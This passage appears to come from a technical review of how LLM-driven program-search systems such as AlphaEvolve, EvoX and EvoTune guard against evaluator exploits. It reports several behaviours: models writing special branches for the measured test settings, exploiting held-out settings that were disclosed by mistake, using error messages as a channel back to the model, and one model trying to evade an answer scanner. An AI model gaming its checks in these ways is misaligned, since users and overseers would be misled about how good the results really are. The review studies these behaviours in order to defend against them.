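- For data-center scheduling, AlphaEvolve evolved a rule in a simulator that used past workloads. The team then tested the rule on recent workloads that the search hadn't seen. After Google introduced the rule across its data centers, measurements agreed with the simulator, and the rule recovered 0.7% of computing capacity on average.
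- For matrix multiplication on Google's AI chips, the program chose how to split up the work for inputs of different shapes. Half of the collected shapes guided the search, and the team kept the other half for testing. The paper reports an average speedup of 23% but doesn't compare the two halves.

Both projects also limited what an evolved program could break. The scheduling rule only ranked machines that the existing system had found suitable for a job, so it couldn't produce an invalid assignment.

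Gallego's experiments show how much a held-out test can catch. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 tried to speed up GPU programs on 22 tasks. In each round, the model saw the best program so far and detailed results for its last attempt. At the end, Gallego ran the best program in a setting the search hadn't measured.

In 53 runs the program became at least 5% faster in the measured settings. In 16 of those runs (30%), the gain didn't carry over to the held-out setting. In two of the 16, this was because the hardware was already at its limit there. Nine others had optimized only the measured case. For example, every measured setting of one cryptographic task used polynomials of degree 2. Claude wrote a special branch for degree 2 that made the program 8.14 times faster, but at degree 3 it ran at 0.90 times the original speed.

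The test also has to measure speed. Eight of those nine programs gave correct answers in the held-out setting but were slower than the original, so a test of correctness alone would have passed them.

A held-out test loses its value if the model knows what is in it. Three of Gallego's task descriptions named the held-out setting by mistake, and four programs contained a special branch for it and passed. When Gallego repeated those tasks without naming the setting, all four branches disappeared. In one case the held-out speed fell from 2.31 times the original to 0.68 times. The model can still guess an undisclosed setting if it comes from a short public list. One model wrote a branch for a standard hash size without any hint.

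Held-out data can't reveal a flaw that the search and held-out evaluators share. If neither checks that the schedule is complete, a program that skips transactions will score well on new workloads too. Held-out data also becomes less useful as a test with reuse, because a user who restarts the search after every bad held-out result slowly feeds information from the test back into the search.

Proper use of held-out data may be uncommon. Yang and Shi audited 27 self-improving systems for recommendation and ranking and found none that reported how much results varied between sessions on a sealed test set.

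### Hiding the scoring code

Some newer systems use coding agents, which can open files and run commands, so they may be able to read the evaluator itself. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Autonomy Belongs*, say that AdaEvolve, EvoX and CORAL instruct their components to read it. The paper's own system, EvoTrias, keeps the evaluator private by blocking attempts to open the scoring code and returning only a program's validity, score and summary metrics.

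To measure the effect, the team evolved a signal filter using CORAL with one agent, CORAL with four agents, and EvoTrias, both with the scoring code visible and with it hidden. They ran each version three times. The table shows scores averaged across the three set-ups.

| Test data | Code visible | Code hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases used in the search | 0.795 | 0.702 |
| New cases of the same kinds | 0.750 | 0.698 |
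| New kinds of signal and noise | 0.712 | 0.704 |

Showing the code raised the score by 0.093 on the cases used in the search but by less than 0.01 on new kinds of signal. More than half of the 0.093 gain remained on new cases of the kinds used in the search, so a user who expects only such cases would do better to show the code.

The average also hides a difference between the set-ups. With the code visible, CORAL with one agent kept a lead of 0.066 on the new kinds of signal, while the other two set-ups scored 0.020 lower. With three runs per version, a difference of 0.020 could be chance. On circle packing, where the evaluator scores one fixed problem, seeing the code changed the score by less than 1%.

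### Error messages as a way out

An evolved program runs while the evaluator's test data is in memory, and its code can set the text of its own error messages. If the system returns those messages in full, a program can send test data back to the model by raising an error that contains it.

*AgenticEvolve* (2026) reports an audit of 90 runs in which models designed heuristics. The evaluator returned full error traces for failed programs. The traces for 120 of 131 failures showed where the evaluator's file was stored, though no program used that information.

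In two bin-packing runs, the model used errors to send results back. In one, a DeepSeek model first tested whether the system would return an error message. A later program simulated about 150 packing rules and reported their rankings in its error text. In the other, a GLM model returned its program's internal counters.

Neither run extracted hidden test data. The 150 rules ran on sequences the program had generated itself, so even a long ranking of them contained no information about the evaluator's cases. The same method could have returned the item sizes, and the team later restricted the feedback.

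A user could close this channel by returning only the type of error and the line where it occurred, which takes about a dozen bits. This would hurt the search more on some tasks than on others. In the Kaggle competitions that Gideoni and colleagues studied, programs rarely ran until the model had seen the errors.

### A second agent that looks for exploits

Vesper, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, has a second agent read each program after the evaluator scores it. If the agent judges that the program exploits the evaluator, the program can't become a parent. This can catch exploits that nobody anticipated, and it stops them from spreading even if the flaw in the evaluator hasn't been fixed.

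The test used circle packing with 26 circles, a budget of 40 million tokens, and two runs per version. GPT-5.2-Codex wrote the programs in some versions and the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini in others.

| Model | Agent can read records of earlier attempts | Programs flagged | Best valid score with detection | Best valid score without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
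| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

These figures don't support the paper's statement that detection improved results for the larger model. Without detection, the larger model's runs contained scores above 10 billion. After the team discarded every score above 3, the best score was no higher with detection than without it. Detection also used tokens that could have gone to the search, and the larger model produced about a quarter fewer programs with it.

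A simple check would have caught the most extreme scores during the run. The circles can't cover more than the area of the unit square, which limits the sum of 26 radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. A false score of 2.64 would pass that check, so a second agent could be worth using for scores below the limit. The experiment doesn't show how reliable the agent was, because nobody independently checked which programs were exploits.

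### Criticizing the evaluator before the run

Users can also look for flaws before the search starts. The AlphaEvolve interface that Bäuerle and colleagues studied includes a critique agent whose prompt lists exploits the development team had already seen. Users can also run the initial program in a sandbox and inspect its scores and pictures before starting a search that may last days.

This adds little overhead and can remove a flaw altogether, whereas an agent like Vesper's has to catch every program that exploits the flaw. Bäuerle and colleagues say the approach was effective against common exploits, but they didn't measure its effect, and other exploits still got through. A critic that works from known patterns is likely to miss tricks such as a list with a false length.

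### Read-only scoring code and sandboxes

A sandbox can also limit which files a program reads or changes. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict version. Its benchmark is related to program search, but tests whether a model can improve an agent harness, the software that gives another model its tools and instructions.

The model that improves the harness may read the answers and results for 160 validation tasks, but it can write only to the harness and a scratch area. Each trial gets a read-only copy of the harness and a task without its answer. The scoring code stays on a separate host. After the search ends, 448 other tasks determine the final result, and none of those results go back to the model.

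These barriers protect the scoring code and the held-out answers, but they don't stop the search from fitting the validation tasks. For three of the nine models, the paper gives the final harness's validation score, so we can compare it with the held-out score.

| Model | Validation tasks | Held-out tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 45.4 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42.6 | 39.1 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 45.9 | 38.7 |

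Some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty between the two sets, even though Huang and colleagues tried to match them.

The harness can also search the web, where benchmark answers may be available. A scanner checks tool output for known answer files, and a second model then reads the complete record of every run. Only MiniMax M3 tried to evade the scanner. The second model caught it, and the team set the affected scores to zero. Huang and colleagues didn't run the benchmark without these guards, so the results don't show how much cheating they prevented.

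Read-only files don't help if the evaluator runs the evolved program's code inside its own process, as happened with the list that gave a false length. A safer design would have the program write its answer to a file as plain numbers and let a separate process score the file. This still wouldn't fix an evaluator that lacks a necessary rule, such as the requirement to schedule every transaction.

### When does richer feedback become a problem?

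Richer feedback can speed up a search, but it also gives the model more information about how the evaluator scores programs. The signal-filter experiment is the clearest evidence of this trade-off, because showing the code raised the score much more than it raised performance on new kinds of signal. Gallego's comparison with and without the test settings disclosed supports the same conclusion for task descriptions.

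For ordinary scores and error messages, the evidence for the trade-off is mostly theoretical so far. The mathematical limits show what a model could do with the information, and the bin-packing runs show that models sometimes open a channel on purpose. No experiment seems to have varied the amount of feedback in a program search and counted the resulting exploits.

There is also evidence that richer feedback needn't harm results on new data. The failed cases in Yang and Shi's experiments usually improved held-out scores, as did the record of edits that Lin and colleagues added.

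The number of bits may therefore matter less than what they describe. An explanation of why a program is slow can help on any input, while a list of the exact test inputs mainly helps on those inputs. One way to keep most of the benefit would be to draw detailed feedback from one set of cases, choose parents by their scores on a second, and keep a third for the final test. The model could then get detailed feedback on its failures without receiving the cases that decide which programs survive. This needs more test cases, and running them is slow when each evaluation takes hours.

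Narrowing the return path would gain almost nothing for a problem such as cap sets, because the evaluator checks results against a complete public definition and there are no hidden cases to fit.

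## When does a run change more than the next prompt?

In most runs, results reach the model only through the programs, scores and messages in its next prompt. Some systems also use the results to rewrite the instructions, change the rule that picks programs, or train the model itself. Outside the run, engineers can use a good result to speed up training of the next model. These changes vary in how long they last, and some are much harder to inspect than others.

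### Rewriting the instructions

A meta-prompt is a set of instructions that a model writes and improves during the run. AlphaEvolve can add a step that generates meta-prompts, and it evolves them in a separate database, much as it evolves programs. Novikov and colleagues don't explain how the system scores the meta-prompts.

An evaluator can't run an instruction, so the open system CodeEvolve judges each prompt by the programs it has led to. *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's fitness as the best score among those programs. If prompt A led to programs that scored 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and prompt B to three that each scored 0.7, A's fitness is 0.9 and B's is 0.7, although B's programs are better on average. This rule suits a search that needs only one excellent program, but it favors prompts that the system has used often. If two prompts are equally good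 and the system has used one 20 times and the other once, the first has the higher fitness about 95% of the time.

CodeEvolve creates and tests a new prompt in four steps.

1. It picks a program and an earlier prompt at random.
2. A model reads both and writes a richer prompt.
3. The generator uses the new prompt to write a new version of the program.
4. The evaluator scores the new program, which gives the prompt its first score.

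At other times, CodeEvolve refines a strong program and gives the model the prompt that produced it. If a program scored well by exploiting the evaluator, the model would receive that program's prompt too, and the false score would also become the prompt's fitness.

For packing 26 circles, the best evolved prompt adds eight suggested approaches to the original, including a geometric starting layout followed by numerical optimization. The best program works that way, but according to comments in its code, the layout came from one of the inspiration programs, so the new instructions may not be the reason.

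There is little evidence that meta-prompts help. Novikov and colleagues switched them off in AlphaEvolve's matrix-multiplication task and got worse results, but again published only curves, and they didn't repeat the test on kissing numbers. Assumpção and colleagues never removed meta-prompting alone, but they compared steps that write a new prompt with ordinary refinement steps, on parents of similar quality.

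| Problem and parent programs | Improved by a step with a new prompt | Improved by a refinement step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circle packing, weakest quarter | 42% | 74% |
| Circle packing, best quarter | 0% | 13% |
| Second autocorrelation inequality, weakest quarter | 59% | 64% |
| Second autocorrelation inequality, best quarter | 3% | 12% |

Assumpção and colleagues conclude that new prompts broaden the search among weak programs while refinement improves strong ones. But refinement did better in all four rows. New prompts may still help by producing unusual programs that lead to better ones later, but these figures can't show whether they do.

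### Changing the search rule

*EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lets a model rewrite the search strategy, the rule that builds prompts. The strategy determines which program becomes the parent, which others appear as inspiration, and whether the prompt asks for a small refinement, a redesign or any kind of change.

1. Use the current strategy for a fixed window of proposals, set at 10% of the budget.
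2. Measure how much the best score rose during the window.
3. If it rose too little, ask a model for a new strategy. The model sees earlier strategies, how well each did, and a statistical summary of the programs found so far.
4. Check that the new strategy works and switch to it, keeping all the programs.

EvoX rates each strategy with the formula

J = (s_end − s_start) × log(1 + s_start) / √W

where s_start and s_end are the best scores before and after the window, and W is the number of proposals in it. The logarithm gives more credit for gains from a high starting point, where progress is usually harder. A gain of 0.05 counts about 31% more from 0.7 than from 0.5.

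In one run, EvoX evolved a program that filters noise out of a signal. It started with random sampling and changed strategy four times.

| Iteration | New strategy | Main gain that followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | Refine the single best program | No breakthrough |
| 40 | Combine programs that do well on different goals | +0.119 |
| 60 | Ask for redesigns and try neglected parents | +0.056 |
| 90 | Make small changes to the top programs | +0.022 |

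The final score was 34% higher than with random sampling throughout, which is a weak baseline. Liu and colleagues made a better comparison on the problem of placing points in a triangle. They started from each of four established strategies and either kept it fixed or let it evolve. The evolving versions kept improving after the fixed ones stalled, but this result comes from a single problem.

A strategy's rating also depends on when EvoX used it, because a method that works on a varied population may fail on a narrow one. An evaluator exploit would distort the rating more. In the transaction-scheduling task, an exploit that raised the best score from about 4,300 to 21,300 would give its strategy a rating 170 times as high as a legitimate gain of 100 would. EvoX would then tend to base new strategies on the one that produced the exploit.

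### Training the generator on pairs of programs

In the systems described so far, the generator's weights stay fixed. EvoTune (Surina, Mansouri and colleagues, 2025, *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs*) updates them by alternating FunSearch-style search with training. It builds its training data from several answers to the same prompt, pairing programs from the higher-scoring half with programs from the lower-scoring half, and programs that ran with programs that failed. It drops pairs whose better program scores too low.

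The training method, direct preference optimization, makes the better program in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. It uses only the order of the two programs, so a score difference of 0.01 has the same effect as a difference of 0.5. Unlike FunSearch, EvoTune also feeds failures back to the model, by training it away from them.

To keep the generator's answers varied, Surina and colleagues start each round of training again from the original model, use pairs from the whole search, and penalize drifting too far from the original.

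The EvoTune paper compared its method to the same search with a frozen model, using ten runs per condition and 22,400 programs per run. The table shows the average gap to the optimum on new test problems for the best 50 bin-packing programs, where lower is better.

| Model | Frozen | Trained during the search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.77 | 3.21 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 3.19 | 2.80 |
| Granite 3.1 2B | 2.97 | 2.82 |

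Training also helped on the other two tasks, though only slightly on route planning. The comparison matches the number of programs but not the compute. Training uses extra compute, so a frozen model given the same total could have written more programs. The models were also tiny by current standards.

### When the reward isn't the program's score

A generator can also learn from a reward that differs from the score. In *From Search to Signal*, the reward estimates how useful a program will be to the rest of the search:

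reward = valid × admitted × exposure

The first two terms are each 1 or 0. A program is valid if it runs and gets a finite score, and the system admits it only if no stored program has the same score. Exposure is an estimate of how often the selection rules would use the program as a parent, and it depends mostly on the program's rank.

Suppose the generator writes four answers to one prompt, and the database already holds at least ten programs. These figures leave out a bonus for programs whose descriptions use unusual words.

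| Answer | Reward | Reward minus the group average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New best program | 0.43 | +0.31 |
| Program that enters in tenth place | 0.04 | −0.07 |
| Program that beats its parent but ties a stored score | 0 | −0.12 |
| Program that crashes | 0 | −0.12 |

Training makes answers above the group average more likely, so here it favors only the new best program. How far that program leads doesn't matter, because its exposure depends on its rank.

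The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model, with 2,000 answers per run and seven runs per condition. The new method extends CALM, whose own reward compares each program with its best parent.

| Task | Frozen model | CALM's reward | New reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traveling salesman, tour cost (lower is better) | 6.222 | 6.216 | 6.193 |
| Vehicle routing, route cost (lower is better) | 9.14 | 9.17 | 8.92 |
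| Bin packing, gap (lower is better) | 1.38% | 1.22% | 0.97% |
| Orienteering, prize collected (higher is better) | 14.84 | 14.80 | 14.79 |

Only the traveling-salesman gain over the frozen model is clearly larger than chance would explain. The researchers had used results from that task to choose the reward, so the gain is weak evidence that the reward would help on other tasks.

Training can also teach the generator to avoid failure by matching the parent's score, which doesn't advance the search. Given the same traveling-salesman prompts, models trained on CALM's reward tied the best parent's score with 85% of their valid programs, compared with 7% for models trained on the new reward.

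The team directly tested whether trained weights carry progress from one search to another by loading three trained models into new searches with empty databases. All three beat the frozen model, by 0.002, 0.059 and 0.041 in tour cost, but the sample is too small to rule out chance.

### Training for a single discovery

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, train a much larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on one problem at a time. Their method, TTT-Discover, needs one outstanding solution and doesn't need a model that performs well on average. It therefore weights each answer by

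w = exp(βR) / average of exp(βR)

where R is the answer's reward, here usually the score itself or one divided by the running time, and β sets how strongly the best answers dominate.

If four answers score 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, training for the average would make the last two more likely. With β = 10, the four answers' weights minus 1 are −0.87, −0.65, −0.05 and +1.58, so training favors only the best answer. This makes a flawed evaluator more dangerous, because an exploit with an inflated score would get nearly all the positive weight in its group. The method limits how far each group can shift the model and penalizes drift from the model's original weights, which would slow the damage but not prevent it.

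A run has 50 training steps with 512 answers each and costs about $500. In a contest to speed up a GPU program, the method's best program took 1,161 microseconds on an H100, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also plotted the scores of all proposals at four points in the run, and the whole distribution moved upward. This is more direct evidence that the proposals improved than a rising best score would be. But the starting programs in the prompts improved during the run too, so the plot doesn't isolate the effect of training.

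*Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) trains only one of its two models. An 8-billion-parameter model, trained on the scores, suggests a change in words, and a much stronger frozen model, GLM-5.2, writes the code. When one model both plans and codes, training can penalize a good idea because of a bug. This can still happen with separate models, since a failed implementation lowers the idea's reward, but training then concentrates on choosing ideas.

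On a task of packing irregular pieces, training the small adviser also cost about 58% less than training a 120-billion-parameter model directly, and the scores were similar (83.19 and 83.72). With GLM-5.2 writing the code, the system scored 91.89, compared with 78.36 for OpenEvolve using the same model. But the new system made 3,840 attempts and OpenEvolve had only 500 iterations, so we can't attribute the gap to training alone.

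*CURIO* (2026) adds a curiosity signal to training to encourage exploration. The signal is based on a predictor's error in forecasting what happens next, not on the score.

### Speeding up the training of the next Gemini

AlphaEvolve's results have also sped up the training of Gemini, the model that generates its programs. AlphaEvolve found a rule for splitting up matrix multiplications that made them 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, according to Novikov and colleagues. If "23% faster" means 1.23 times the old speed, these multiplications previously took about 5% of the training time, so no speedup of them could have saved more than that.

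The improvement reaches the next model through several steps.

1. AlphaEvolve finds a faster rule, and engineers test it.
2. Engineers put the rule into the software that trains Gemini.
3. Google trains a new model, which can take months.
4. The AlphaEvolve team adopts the new model as its generator.

Novikov and colleagues say this loop takes "on the order of months" and call the gains moderate. People decide at each step whether to continue. The loop also starts by saving engineers' time, since AlphaEvolve tuned the operation in days and this had previously taken months.

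Speeding up a model's training is different from training it on the search's results. AlphaEvolve's new rule changes how the chips divide up a multiplication but not the answer, apart from possible rounding differences. The next Gemini therefore learns nothing about the rule, the evaluator or the programs AlphaEvolve tried, and can benefit only if Google uses the saved time for more training or experiments. In EvoTune, the scores directly determine how the weights change, so training can teach the model to repeat an exploit found during the search.

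AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit in an upcoming Google AI chip by removing unnecessary bits. Chip designers checked the change, and other design software later found the same improvement independently. A faulty circuit would be much harder to correct than faulty software once Google had manufactured the chip.

### What remains after the run?

Users can read evolved instructions and search strategies because they are text or code, but trained weights are much harder to inspect. The best way to see what training changed is to give the original and trained models the same prompts and compare their answers.

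Undoing the training is often easier than detecting its effects. TTT-Discover and several similar systems store what the model learned in a small set of added weights, which a user can delete. If EvoTune had trained on an exploit, a user could remove the affected pairs and retrain the original model.

| What changed | What remains | Who could notice | How to reverse it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
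| Instructions | Text in the prompt database | Anyone who reads the evolved prompts | Restore the original prompt |
| Search rule | Strategies and their ratings, though new EvoX runs start from random sampling | Anyone who reads the strategies | Start a new run |
| Generator's weights | A trained model or added weights, if the user saves them | Someone who compares both models on the same prompts | Return to the original model |
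| Gemini's training software | The faster rule, for as long as Google uses it | Engineers who read the rule and measure its speed | Restore the old rule, though existing models keep their weights |
| A future base model, if Google trains it on search results | Changes in every product that uses the model | Google's evaluators, and outside testers if the behavior shows | Retrain the model or replace it |
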